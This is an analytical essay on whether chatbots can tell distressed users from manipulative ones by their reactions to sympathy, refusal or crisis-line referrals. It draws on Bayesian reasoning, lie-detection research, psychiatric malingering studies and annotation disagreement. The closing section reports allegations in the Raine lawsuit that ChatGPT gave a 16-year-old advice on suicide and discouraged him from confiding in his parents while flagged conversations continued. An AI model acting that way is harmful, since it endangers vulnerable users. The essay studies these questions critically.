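# Inferring User Intent from Reactions to an AI's Empathy, Refusal or Redirection

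## The inference from reaction to intent

Chatbots such as ChatGPT regularly receive messages from people who may be thinking of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot typically offers some sympathy, withholds anything dangerous and points to help elsewhere. The user's reply is new evidence, and it is tempting to use it to decide whether the person is suffering or pretending to suffer to get something.

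In an invented case, a user writes late in the evening that the month has been awful and that they cannot sleep, then asks how much of a prescription medicine is too much. The chatbot says this sounds exhausting, asks whether the user is safe and gives the number of a crisis line, but does not answer the question about the medicine. The user replies, "stop giving me hotlines and just answer".

The user's seven words fit two readings. In the first, the user is in trouble and feels brushed off. They have seen the number before, perhaps rung it, and after working up to saying something they got what looked like a stock reply. Their irritation is part of the state they are in, and the question about the medicine may be the most dangerous thing in the conversation. In the second, the awful month is a cover story. The user wanted information that chatbots tend to withhold, guessed that a sad story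 would soften the refusal, and is now pushing past the sympathy, which they never wanted.

A more ordinary possibility is that the user takes the medicine, has slept badly, and wants to know the safe limit. They may find the crisis line irrelevant. This user is neither in danger nor deceiving anyone, so a system that considers only those two explanations will misjudge them either way.

### Interventions and reactions

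An intervention is a chatbot's response to possible risk. Empathy means acknowledging what the user seems to feel. Refusal means declining all or part of a request; the chatbot in the example talked about the user's month and withheld only the figure. Redirection means urging the user towards help outside the conversation, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes three similar interventions, but its "redirecting" covers any safer alternative.

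Redirection often means giving the user a phone number. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT refers people in the United States to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, people in Britain to the helpline Samaritans, and everyone else to an international directory. ChatGPT can also direct a user to a particular person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a setting that lets a user nominate one adult. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that adult, and trained staff review the situation before any alert goes out.

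Real AI replies mix empathy, refusal and redirection, which makes users' reactions harder to interpret. The user in the example complains about the hotline and the missing answer but doesn't mention the sympathy, and this omission is poor evidence of how they respond to sympathy.

A reaction is whatever the user says or does in the turns after an intervention. Users may accept the intervention, with anything from a word of thanks to a promise to call the crisis line, though the chatbot usually cannot tell whether they do. They may dispute it by saying that they are not suicidal, that the number is useless, or that adults may ask what they like. Others insult the chatbot or rephrase the request, perhaps adding a new reason. Users may also change the subject, and sometimes return to the original request twenty messages later. One message can combine several of these reactions.

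Silence is hard to interpret because a chat log doesn't show why a user stopped replying. Someone who left to call a friend looks the same as someone who gave up or opened a different chatbot. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. A language model played the users, with instructions to leave once it expected nothing more of value from the chatbot, and many of these simulated users left in apparent frustration. Nine in ten were designed to have some level of suicide risk, so most of the users who could leave were ones a chatbot should worry about. This is only weak evidence about human beings, because the simulated users were a model following instructions, but it is a reason not to assume that a user who leaves abruptly was never serious.

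### Genuine distress and strategic manipulation

Genuine distress means real suffering or danger, whether or not the person states it openly or politely. Some people in danger show it to almost no one. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She later died. For such a user, the conversation may be the only place where anyone could notice the danger, and telling them to "talk to someone you trust" means asking them to do what they have been avoiding.

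Distress is also not always obvious in what a user writes. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, and published the results in August 2026. Newer models did much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes responded badly when it was expressed through a practical or creative task, such as help with a farewell note.

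Strategic manipulation means presenting a false or exaggerated state or purpose in order to obtain something. Rudeness does not meet this definition, and neither does wanting something the chatbot avoids providing. A user who truthfully says they want to die and demands the figure has not deceived anyone, but is also the user the figure would harm most. A request can therefore be unsafe to answer even when the user is not being manipulative, which is easy to miss when the choice is framed as one between an honest user and a dishonest one.

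### Four premises

To get from "stop giving me hotlines" to a conclusion about the user, and from there to a decision about what to do, a system needs four things to be true:

1. People in genuine distress and people engaged in strategic manipulation react differently to the same intervention.
2. The difference shows in the text.
3. A system can read that difference.
4. Acting on the reading does more good than harm.

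Any of these can fail while the others hold, and each gets its own test below.

Even if one kind of user feels abandoned on seeing the crisis-line number and the other merely feels thwarted, both may type the same sentence. A telephone counsellor could also hear the user's voice, pauses and breathing, but a chatbot in a text conversation has only the words and perhaps the time between messages.

There is fairly encouraging evidence that AI systems can read tone in general. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that reviewed millions of conversations and picked up problems users had only implied through subtle shifts in tone. But OpenAI was looking for faults in its models, so it treated a change in tone as a sign that the chatbot had done something wrong. Inferring intent from a reaction means treating the same change as a sign of what the user is after. Both can be true of one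 message. A clumsy intervention will annoy honest and dishonest users alike, so anyone inferring motives from annoyance first has to discount the part the chatbot caused. It is not obvious how to do that from a single conversation.

The last premise is about consequences. Knowing whether a user is suffering or manipulative is useful only if the best replies to them differ, in which case misreading the user can lead to a worse reply. Experts also disagree about which replies are good. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rated the chatbot's replies in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. That is reasonable agreement for a hard judgement, but it leaves many replies that one expert would consider helpful and another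 would consider a mistake.

People who build tests for chatbots already rely on a version of this inference. When a chatbot in VERA-MH detects possible risk and the simulated user then denies any suicidal thoughts, Belli and colleagues count the item on guiding the user to human care as not relevant. The user's reaction thus determines what the chatbot is expected to do next. This rule is sensible if most denials are true. But the test also varies how open its simulated users are about their thoughts, presumably because real people vary in the same way, and a guarded person at high risk is the kind of person who might deny having suicidal thoughts.

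### Two neighbouring problems

Reading a reaction is different from classifying a single message. A message classifier labels one piece of text, for example as "possible self-harm". By September 2025, ChatGPT had begun to switch conversations on sensitive topics to a more careful model "on a per-message basis", according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog.

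Intent is hard to judge from a single message because people do not put everything in one. Belli and colleagues note that a user may mention suicidal thoughts only after many turns, and then only in passing or indirectly. They add that a reply that is harmless once can do harm when the chatbot keeps repeating it. This might well be true of hotline referrals for the user who is sick of them. By May 2026 OpenAI was training ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier signs of distress, including signs from separate conversations.

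Inference from reactions uses a narrower part of that context, the user's response to something the chatbot did, so the intervention serves almost as a test. Seen alone, "stop giving me hotlines and just answer" is a rude message with no stated risk. It matters only alongside the awful month, the question about the medicine and the chatbot's reply to that question. OpenAI reports gains from using context as a whole but gives no separate figure for how much users' responses to its interventions contribute.

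Predicting who will attempt suicide is also a different problem. It concerns a future event, and researchers check the prediction by waiting to see what happens. The inference from reactions concerns whether a person is suffering now and whether what they have said about themselves is true. The answers can differ, since someone in great distress may never attempt suicide, and someone who invented the awful month may be in danger for reasons they have not mentioned.

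Rarity makes both problems harder. OpenAI explains this with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the test catches every sick person and wrongly flags one healthy person in a hundred, then among 10,000 people it will flag one sick person and about a hundred healthy ones.

Distress should be more common among users who have triggered an intervention than among users at large, so anyone interpreting their reactions starts from a higher base rate. The size of the difference depends on how readily the chatbot intervenes. A chatbot that offers a crisis line whenever someone mentions a bad day will get reactions mainly from people who are fine. How much a reaction should change the estimated probability of distress then depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the reaction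 is among distressed users as among the rest.

### How many people this concerns

OpenAI published the best-known estimate of how often users show signs of suicidal thinking or intent on 27 October 2025. In a given week, around 0.15% of active users had conversations that included explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Ideation means thoughts of suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan. The message figure therefore includes hints and passing thoughts that the user figure leaves out. OpenAI called both numbers initial and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed.

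Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* set the 0.15% estimate against a user base of more than 800 million a week. That works out at about 1.2 million people, the figure that Belli and colleagues also use. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese news site DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relayed a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share had stayed at 0.15%, that would mean some 1.8 million people a week. This figure is uncertain because the percentage dates from more than a year earlier, and both the models and the people using them have changed in that time.

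The definition matters as much as the date. The medical information service epocrates reported on an analysis of 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations, which found that the prevalence of mental health use depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined it. Under a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, the figure was 0.21%. This figure covers more than suicidal intent and comes from a different set of conversations, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's number.

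OpenAI's estimate also counts people by what they write, which doesn't quite match who is in danger. The 0.15% can include someone who types a suicidal statement as a ruse or to see what the chatbot will do, and it might leave out the user with the awful month, who never mentioned suicide.

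## How much a reaction can tell

If every manipulative user and every distressed user argued with a crisis-line referral, arguing would not help tell the two groups apart.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on how much a sign is worth. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the odds of manipulation before and after the reaction. The likelihood ratio is the share of manipulative users who react in a given way, divided by the share of distressed users who do. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

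In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000 ambiguous conversations, 200 with manipulative users and 800 with distressed ones, so the probability of manipulation is 20% and the odds are 1 to 4. The chatbot refers everyone to a crisis line, and 90% of the manipulative users and 60% of the distressed ones push back. The likelihood ratio for pushback is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, which raises the odds of manipulation to 1.5 to 4 and the probability to about 27%.

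Counting people gives the same answer. Of the 660 users who push back, 180 are manipulative and 480 are distressed. A system that flagged all of them would catch 90% of the manipulative users, but about 73% of the people it flagged would be distressed. Whether a 27% chance of manipulation justifies treating a user differently depends on how much harm comes from suspecting a distressed user and from missing a manipulative one.

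Even if every manipulative user pushed back, the ratio would rise only to 1.67 and the probability of manipulation to 29%, because so many distressed users push back too. From this starting point, a sign needs a ratio of 4 to raise the probability to 50%, and 36 to raise it to 90%. Strong evidence of manipulation therefore has to be something that distressed people rarely do. Rejecting a crisis line is a poor candidate, since people with more severe suicidal thoughts tend to be less willing to accept help.

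Accepting the referral is more informative in this example. Only 20 manipulative users accept it, compared with 320 distressed ones, so the probability of manipulation falls from 20% to about 6%. This estimate holds as long as manipulative users don't bother to fake acceptance.

The example also leaves out users who are neither distressed nor manipulative. They may push back too, and the more of them who do, the weaker pushing back is as a sign of manipulation.

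### Repeated refusals

A user who refuses help ten times looks like a much clearer case of manipulation than one who refuses once. If each refusal were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, ten would have a combined ratio of about 58 and raise the probability of manipulation from 20% to 94%.

The multiplication is valid only if, within each group, one refusal doesn't make the next more likely. But someone who objects to crisis lines at the first mention, perhaps because of a long wait on hold last year, will probably still object at the tenth. In the extreme case, everyone who refuses once refuses every time, so ten refusals have the same ratio as one and the probability stays at 27%. More realistically, suppose that after each refusal, 95% of the manipulative users and 90% of the distressed users refuse again. Ten refusals then have a combined ratio of about 2.4, and the probability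 reaches 38%.

Research on lying gives some reason to expect this kind of dependence. *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine's summary of three decades of work, reports that people show large and lasting differences in how honest they seem, and that these have little to do with whether they are honest. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, in which volunteers judged videos of people lying or telling the truth, found that speakers differed reliably in how believable they were. If the same is true in writing, a user whose manner seems suspicious in one message will probably seem suspicious in the next, and a system that adds up the suspicious messages is counting the same manner several times.

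By the tenth time a user refuses a referral, they may be reacting to the repetition itself. A different kind of offer would provide more new evidence of their intent than the same phone number again.

### The chatbot's part in the reaction

The example assumes that 60% of distressed users object, but that share depends on the referral they received. The same irritated seven-word reply is therefore much stronger evidence of manipulation after a good intervention than after a bad one. If the chatbot pastes in a phone number at the first mention of an awful month, perhaps 85% of distressed users will object. With manipulative users still at 90%, the ratio drops to 1.06 and the probability of manipulation rises only from 20% to 21%. If the chatbot instead responds to what the user wrote and explains why it is asking about safety, perhaps only 30% of distressed users will object. The ratio is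 then 3, and the probability rises to 43%.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite an earlier meta-analysis in which interviewers who made the interview mentally harder for the speaker could tell lies from truths 71% of the time, against 56% for standard interviews. Levine also reports that the right questions make answers more revealing. Merely watching someone answer questions makes observers more inclined to believe the person, but no more accurate.

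A crisis-line referral is meant to get someone help, so it would be an odd way to test whether they are lying. Chatbots could ask more searching questions, but it is hard to defend deliberately adding to the mental load of someone who may be suicidal.

To allow for the part its own reply played in a user's annoyance, a system would need an accurate measure of how good the reply was, and experts disagree on that. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about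 suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most.

These figures can't be compared with the agreement among OpenAI's clinicians, which looks much higher, because OpenAI's plain percentages include agreement by chance. The psychiatrists also disagreed in consistent ways. One first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, while another worried about a technically safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". If a user closed the chat, these two might well disagree about whether the chatbot had caused it.

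### Signs that anyone can fake

So far the example assumes that users don't know how the system interprets them. Signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to explain when a listener should believe a message, separates "cheap" signals from "costly" ones. A cheap signal, such as typing "thanks, I'll call them", is easy to send whether it is true or false. A costly signal is harder to fake because it takes effort or some other sacrifice that is worthwhile only if the message is true.

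Suppose manipulative users learn that arguing with a referral arouses suspicion. They start thanking the chatbot for the number before repeating their request, and only 40% of them now push back. Distressed users haven't heard about the rule and still push back 60% of the time. The ratio has fallen to 0.67, so a user who pushes back is now less likely than average to be manipulative, at about 14%. Polite acceptance, with a ratio of 1.5, is now the suspicious reaction. A system that kept applying the old rule would suspect the wrong people, mostly distressed users with no reason to study how chatbots detect manipulation.

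Signals of need persuade people when they harm the person sending them. Gaffney, Adams and colleagues, in *Depression and suicidality as evolved credible signals of need in social conflicts*, tested the idea that depression and suicidality win support from people reluctant to help because they are hard to dismiss. Participants read fictional cases in which someone claimed to be in serious need, while others had reasons not to help and could not check the claim. According to PsyPost's *Study suggests depressive symptoms help victims of adversity elicit support from others* (2022), the more harmful the signal was to the person sending it, the less manipulative that person seemed. Participants believed the person about as much after signs of depression as after a suicide attempt, but they were more willing to act after the attempt.

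The experiment measured whom people believe, not whether they are right. It is also a warning for chatbot designers, because a system that discounted what users said and responded only to signs that took more effort or risk would give people in real need a reason to escalate. Almost everything a user can do in a chat window takes little effort or risk anyway. Persistence takes some time and effort, but a determined manipulator may have more of both than someone in crisis.

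### How well people and machines detect lies

Volunteers in experiments are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. These experiments are the largest body of evidence on whether a skilled reader might do better than a crude rule about pushing back. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no training or equipment and were mostly judging strangers. The judges scored 54%, while guessing would score 50% because half the statements in most samples were lies.

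They correctly identified 61% of the truths and just under 48% of the lies. Since they also called 39% of the truths lies, a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If a user had a 20% chance of being manipulative, a verdict of "lie" would raise that chance to about 24%, and a verdict of "truth" would lower it to about 18%. A verdict of "lie" is therefore weaker evidence than the invented ratio of 1.5 implied.

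Later experiments have produced similar numbers, such as the 55.7% accuracy of judges in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*. Expertise does not seem to help much. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* cites average accuracies between 53% and 55% for both novices and professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists. The 330 adults in *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) also performed around chance, and they overestimated how well they did.

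The more serious challenge is that an accuracy figure such as the 54% means little unless the mix of truths and lies is known. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data with attention to the even split between truths and lies, which is common in experiments but rare in life. People tend to believe what they hear, so they are right more often when more speakers are honest. With the hit rates above, judges facing a group that was 80% honest would be right about 59% of the time without being any better at telling truths from lies. A judge who believed everybody would be right 80% of the time. Likelihood ratios can be applied to a different mix more safely than accuracy figures, provided that judges don't become more suspicious as the mix changes.

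Having only text may hinder lie detection less than people expect. Bond and DePaulo found that people who read transcripts spotted lies about as well as people who heard the speaker, whether or not they also saw them. People who saw the speaker without sound did worst.

Some of their other findings are less encouraging for text. Lies were harder to detect when the speaker had time to prepare, and a user inventing a story about an awful month can take as long as they like to write it. Earlier exposure to the same speaker raised accuracy only from about 52% to 56%, which suggests that consulting a user's past conversations would help only modestly.

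Readers may also rely on the wrong cues. *Why do lie-catchers fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people strongly associate deception with impressions of incompetence. A frightened person writing in the middle of the night could easily send a muddled, contradictory message, which might give that impression.

Computer programs trained on text detect lies better than unaided people. Across 3,653 models from 25 years of research, Loconte and colleagues found an average accuracy of 74.4%, adjusted to an even mix of truths and lies. If the errors fell evenly on both, a verdict of "lie" would have a ratio of about 2.9. The probability that our user is manipulative would rise from 20% to 42%, so distress would still be more likely. Structured methods that people apply by hand reach around 70% accuracy. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) notes that this is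 often considered too low for sensitive real-life settings.

Even 74.4% may be an overestimate. About four in ten of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed dealt with fake reviews, and only one in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check. Testing a model on a new dataset lowered its accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on average. In some earlier studies, performance dropped to chance when a program trained on one kind of lie, such as a false opinion, was tested on another, such as a false intention.

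Individual verbal cues can also fail to replicate. An earlier study found that ferry passengers who told the truth about their travel plans mentioned more specific times than those who lied. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018) closely repeated the procedure in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* and did not find the same difference.

So far, large language models detect deception about as well as people do. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four of them on 700 texts, including court testimony, hotel reviews and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models averaged 54.6% accuracy, almost exactly the human figure. The researchers also told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in some runs gave them passages from the research to consult. Accuracy varied little with the theory, from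 51% to 59%, but the models judged 32% of the texts truthful under one theory and 88% under another.

This result suggests that a developer's instructions for recognising manipulative users may mainly change how often a chatbot treats users as manipulative, with little effect on whether it picks the right ones. Models newer than these four may do better. But when Loconte and colleagues compared methods, large language models did slightly worse than much simpler statistical ones, possibly because researchers had mostly prompted the language models without training them for the task.

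These experiments differ from the inference from reactions in a more basic way, because lie detection requires a statement that could be false, and "Stop giving me hotlines and just answer" is a demand. Lie detection could at most be applied to the user's claims about the awful month and the lost sleep, and even there the only false part might be the reason for mentioning them. The experimenters also knew who had lied, at least in the better studies. Levine points out that most lies in everyday life are discovered afterwards through evidence or a confession, and a chatbot will seldom get either.

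### When readers disagree about distress

A developer could still train a system on conversations that people have labelled "distressed" or "manipulative". The quality of the labels would limit its accuracy, and careful readers often disagree about whether a message shows distress at all.

Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, trained two annotators, who each labeled 1,296 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. One label recorded whether the message called for warmth or concern, and the other whether it called for the doctor to show understanding of what the patient was going through. The annotators disagreed on 315 messages for the first label and 398 for the second. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52 for the first and 0.40 for the second, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect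 agreement. Both scores are moderate and normal for this kind of work.

The lead author then reviewed 50 randomly chosen disputed cases that turned on implied distress. In more than half, a reader could reasonably conclude either that the patient was distressed or that they just wanted a fact. One patient had asked about pain and the menstrual cycle, which the female annotator read as distressing uncertainty and the male annotator read as a request for a diagnosis. The question about how much of a medicine is too much could divide readers in the same way. The proportion rests on one person's judgement, and it could be quite different for messages from people in crisis, since these were ordinary health questions. But the review does show that annotators can disagree without either of them being careless.

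Randhawa and colleagues also trained a classifier, which matched the human label for warmth or concern 92% of the time. They trained and tested it only on messages where both annotators had agreed, which excluded 315 disputed messages, nearly a quarter of the total. But a system that infers intent from reactions would work mainly on messages like the disputed ones, since nobody needs to study a user's reaction when the first message was clear.

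Labels produced by an AI model can also be wrong. The team examined 45 messages in which GPT-4o had identified emotional strain or hardship and the annotators had not. The model's reading was reasonable in 20% to 25% of them. In the rest, it had mistaken physical discomfort for emotional distress. The annotators were Pakistani, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned Western assumptions about what calls for sympathy.

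Labels for manipulation are probably less accurate than labels for distress, because an annotator reading a chat log can't check whether a user's month was really awful. Annotators who take rudeness as a sign of manipulation will mark rude users as manipulative. A system trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and will then score well on any test that the same people labelled. This problem is common in lie-detection research. Loconte and colleagues found that about a quarter of reports had inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, sometimes the impressions of human readers.

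More annotators would reduce random error but wouldn't settle this kind of dispute. If three people vote two to one that a message is manipulative, a majority rule gives it the same label as a unanimous vote would, and the system learns to be more certain than the annotators were. Similarly, Jafari and colleagues found that averaging their three psychiatrists' ratings could produce a standard that none of them held.

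Randhawa and colleagues recommend training systems to keep the differences between annotators instead of combining them into one label. Such a system might estimate that half of careful readers would see distress in the question about the medicine, but it still could not determine which half was right.

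## Distress and manipulation in the same person

A user can be both distressed and manipulative, as when a suicidal person lies about why they want a piece of information. An annotator who has to label every conversation either "distressed" or "manipulative" has no label for that person. The example of 1,000 ambiguous conversations had the same gap, with 200 users classed as manipulative, 800 as distressed and none as both.

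Treating distress and manipulation as separate questions gives four cases, and the question about the medicine could come from any of them.

| | Nothing false | A false or exaggerated state or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **In distress** | Open distress: the user wants to die and admits it when asked | Distress expressed through a tactic: the user wants to die and invents a harmless reason for asking |
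| **Not in distress** | Neither: the user takes the medicine and wants to know the safe limit | A tactic without distress: the user invented the awful month to soften a refusal |

Suppose half of the 200 manipulative users are also in distress and push back as often as the other half. Of the 660 users who push back, 180 (27%) are still manipulative, but only 90 (about 14%) are manipulative without being in distress. If the system detected manipulation perfectly and treated all 200 manipulative users as safe, it would dismiss 100 people in distress.

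The figure of one half is invented. Emergency psychiatry is the best place to look for real cases, because doctors there regularly meet people who feign suicidal thoughts. They call this malingering, which means feigning or exaggerating symptoms for an outside gain, such as a hospital bed.

The Hospitalist's *Suicidal and asking for money for food* describes a malingering patient, "Mr. L", who went to an emergency room after a suicide attempt but was not admitted. A few days later, he harmed himself to make sure he got a bed, at a high risk of death that the article calls inadvertent. A doctor who recognized this motive and sent him home might still have misjudged whether he would survive the week.

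*Malingering in the Emergency Setting* (Zwick, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) describes a 50-year-old man who feigned psychosis and suicidal thoughts to get shelter. He wasn't suicidal, but a man who will pretend to be psychotic for somewhere to sleep is probably suffering from something other than what he claimed. The paper treats malingering as a way of adapting to circumstances. A lonely chatbot user who exaggerates their despair to keep a sympathetic conversation going might be in a similar position.

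A third patient, described in *Malingering of Psychotic Symptoms in Psychiatric Settings*, was a 19-year-old prisoner who was taken to hospital after a suicide attempt and said he heard voices telling him to kill himself. Staff became suspicious because his symptoms became much worse in front of a new psychiatric team, he behaved in an organised way during leisure activities, and medication did not help. They then learned that he had lied about his criminal charges and was trying to get into a psychiatric ward to avoid jail. This is good evidence that he exaggerated the voices. It is much weaker evidence that he staged the suicide attempt, because dread of jail could have made him suicidal as well as given him a motive to feign illness.

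### What happened after a diagnosis of malingering

Case reports show that distress and manipulation can coincide, but not how often. *Suicide and Self-Harm Outcomes Among Psychiatric Emergency Service Patients Diagnosed As Malingering* (2021), in the *Journal of Emergency Medicine*, comes closer to measuring this. It covers 4,710 adult encounters at a psychiatric emergency service over 27 months. Doctors diagnosed malingering in 236 of these encounters (5%). State death records showed that none of the patients with a malingering diagnosis died by suicide within a year of discharge, compared with 16 of the others.

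The researchers concluded that malingering patients had an "apparent low suicide risk", but 236 people are too few to establish that. The 16 suicides came from 4,474 encounters, a rate of about 0.36%. At that rate, 236 people would have 0.84 suicides on average. If both groups had faced the same risk, there would still have been a 43% chance of no suicides in the malingering group. If the malingering group's risk had been twice as high, the chance would have been about 18%.

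With no suicides among 236 malingering patients, the usual 95% upper limit on their suicide rate is about 1.3%, three and a half times the rate among the other patients. It would take about 840 malingering patients with no suicides to show that their risk was lower than the other patients' at the same 95% standard. Their true risk may well be lower, but this result is also compatible with a higher one.

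The self-harm result is more informative because self-harm is much more common than suicide. The researchers had hospital data on later self-harm for 2,689 encounters, 129 of them with a malingering diagnosis. After adjusting for other differences between the patients, they found that those with the diagnosis had 2.52 times the odds of returning to an emergency department for self-harm within a year (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 4.70). The size of the difference is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. If 5% of the other patients came back for self-harm, this odds ratio would mean that about 12% of comparable patients with the diagnosis did.

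This has at least three possible explanations. Doctors may have misdiagnosed some people who were in danger as malingering. Some patients may have been like Mr. L, who was using a tactic but was also at real risk. Finally, people who go to emergency departments for food or shelter go often, so hospitals are more likely to record their self-harm, and they may also have feigned or exaggerated some of the later episodes. The study does not show how much each explanation contributed. Under the first two, a malingering diagnosis was a poor reason to stop worrying about someone. The third weakens that conclusion but does not make the diagnosis evidence of safety.

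These were also diagnoses by clinicians who had met the patient. A chatbot that inferred manipulation from a few irritable messages would have less evidence, and there is no obvious reason why the people it flagged would be safer.

### The word "manipulative"

"Manipulative" is a broader and vaguer accusation than malingering, and clinicians have long disagreed about whether to apply it to patients who harm themselves. The best-known objection comes from Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people who are repeatedly suicidal. In *Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment of Borderline Personality Disorder* (1993), she argued that clinicians who call such patients manipulative often infer an intention from an effect. Suppose a woman harms herself, and her sister cancels a trip and stays with her instead. The self-harm led to the sister's visit, but that doesn't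 show that the woman harmed herself to bring it about.

Linehan was a behaviourist, and in her account the sister's visit could also matter in another way. If people respond to someone's distress only when it becomes extreme, that person may come to express it in more extreme ways without planning to. So "she did it for attention" can mean that she got attention, that getting attention made her more likely to do it again, or that she planned it to get attention. Only the last is manipulation in the ordinary sense, and the evidence people offer for it is often just that she got attention.

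A chatbot's user may learn in the same way. Someone who finds over several weeks that mentioning their suffering gets a warmer reply may start to mention it first, without saying anything untrue. The warmer replies are not evidence that the user set out to get them.

Linehan's argument has limits, though, because a pattern of effects can be evidence of an intention even if an effect alone does not prove one. If symptoms appear only in front of people who can grant a wish, and vanish once it is granted, planning becomes more plausible. The prisoner's sudden decline in front of a new team is this kind of evidence. Learning without planning could produce some of the same pattern, so the inference remains uncertain, but it would be wrong to say that clinicians can never tell.

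Intending to influence someone is also different from deceiving them. Every request for help is an attempt to influence somebody. Chunarova, Migliaccio and Raai (2026), in *Malingering in Psychiatric Admission. Safety vs. Secondary Gain*, describe "conditional suicidality" as a common way for patients to malinger, usually by threatening suicide unless they get something, such as admission. The patient clearly intends the threat to have an effect, but it may be either a bluff or an accurate prediction by someone who has nowhere to go that night.

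The word can also affect how clinicians see what a patient does next. In *Personality Disorder: The Patients Psychiatrists Dislike* (1988), Lewis and Appleby sent psychiatrists descriptions of a patient, some of which mentioned a previous diagnosis of personality disorder. Psychiatrists who read about that diagnosis were more likely to see the patient as manipulative, attention-seeking and in control of their suicidal urges. Chatbots that keep information between conversations could have the same problem if they store a judgement that the user is manipulative.

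### Reasons to keep the diagnosis

Doctors still have reason to diagnose malingering, because some people do feign suicidal thoughts and believing them can do harm. Chunarova and colleagues point to the burden on hospitals and to the risk of giving malingering patients antipsychotic drugs they don't need, which can harm the heart and metabolism. A man who wants shelter is also unlikely to benefit much in the long run from treatment for a psychosis he doesn't have. Zwick and colleagues argue that clinicians who understand why a patient is feigning can respond with more compassion, save resources and protect themselves from burnout.

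An accusation of malingering is also more precise than one of manipulativeness. It means that someone invented or exaggerated particular symptoms for a particular gain, and evidence can count against each part of that. "Manipulative" describes a person's character, and it is hard to say what would refute it.

A formal diagnosis may also be better than a private suspicion. In a study summarised by Simpson (2018) in *Journal Article Annotations*, psychiatrists anonymously reported their suspicions about consecutive emergency patients, and strongly or definitely suspected 20% of malingering. Rumschik (2018), the study itself, reports that both the suspicion and the gain the patient was seeking significantly influenced where the patient went next. In the outcome study, 5% of encounters had a recorded diagnosis, which hints that doctors suspect malingering far more often than they write it down,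 though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different patients and measures. But if suspicion affects care anyway, it may be worth making doctors state their grounds where a colleague can challenge them.

A judgement that someone is feigning distress needs fairly broad grounds. MDedge's *I just saw Big Bird. He was 100 feet tall*, a guide for emergency psychiatrists, warns that no single factor indicates malingering and that no objective test can settle the matter. It adds that most people who come to an emergency room for mental health reasons have a legitimate crisis. Psychiatric Times' *Managing Malingering in the Emergency Setting* (2007) lists warning signs that include evasiveness, a lack of visible distress, emotions that don't fit the patient's account and no meaningful trigger. It recommends checking these against the patient's behaviour in the waiting room, the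 observations of other staff, conversations with people who know the patient, and medical and legal records.

A chatbot can make almost none of these checks. Evasiveness shows up in text, but people who fear being sent to hospital are evasive too. The argument for keeping malingering as a diagnosis depends on investigation, so it gives little support to a chatbot making a similar judgment from how a user reacts to a helpline number.

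Some of the reasons for the diagnosis don't transfer to chatbots either. A chatbot has no hospital beds to ration and doesn't prescribe antipsychotics. If a user exaggerates to get sympathy, giving it does little harm. The chatbot can also withhold dangerous information without first deciding whether the user is lying.

### The Raine case

A California court is now considering what a deceptive user deserves. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

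The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son advice on how to kill himself and discouraged him from confiding in them. According to Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, the lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's own systems detected the danger and flagged 377 messages while the conversations carried on. The parents say that OpenAI had instructed the model to assume users had the best intentions, and that this instruction weakened the safeguards meant to steer suicidal users towards help.

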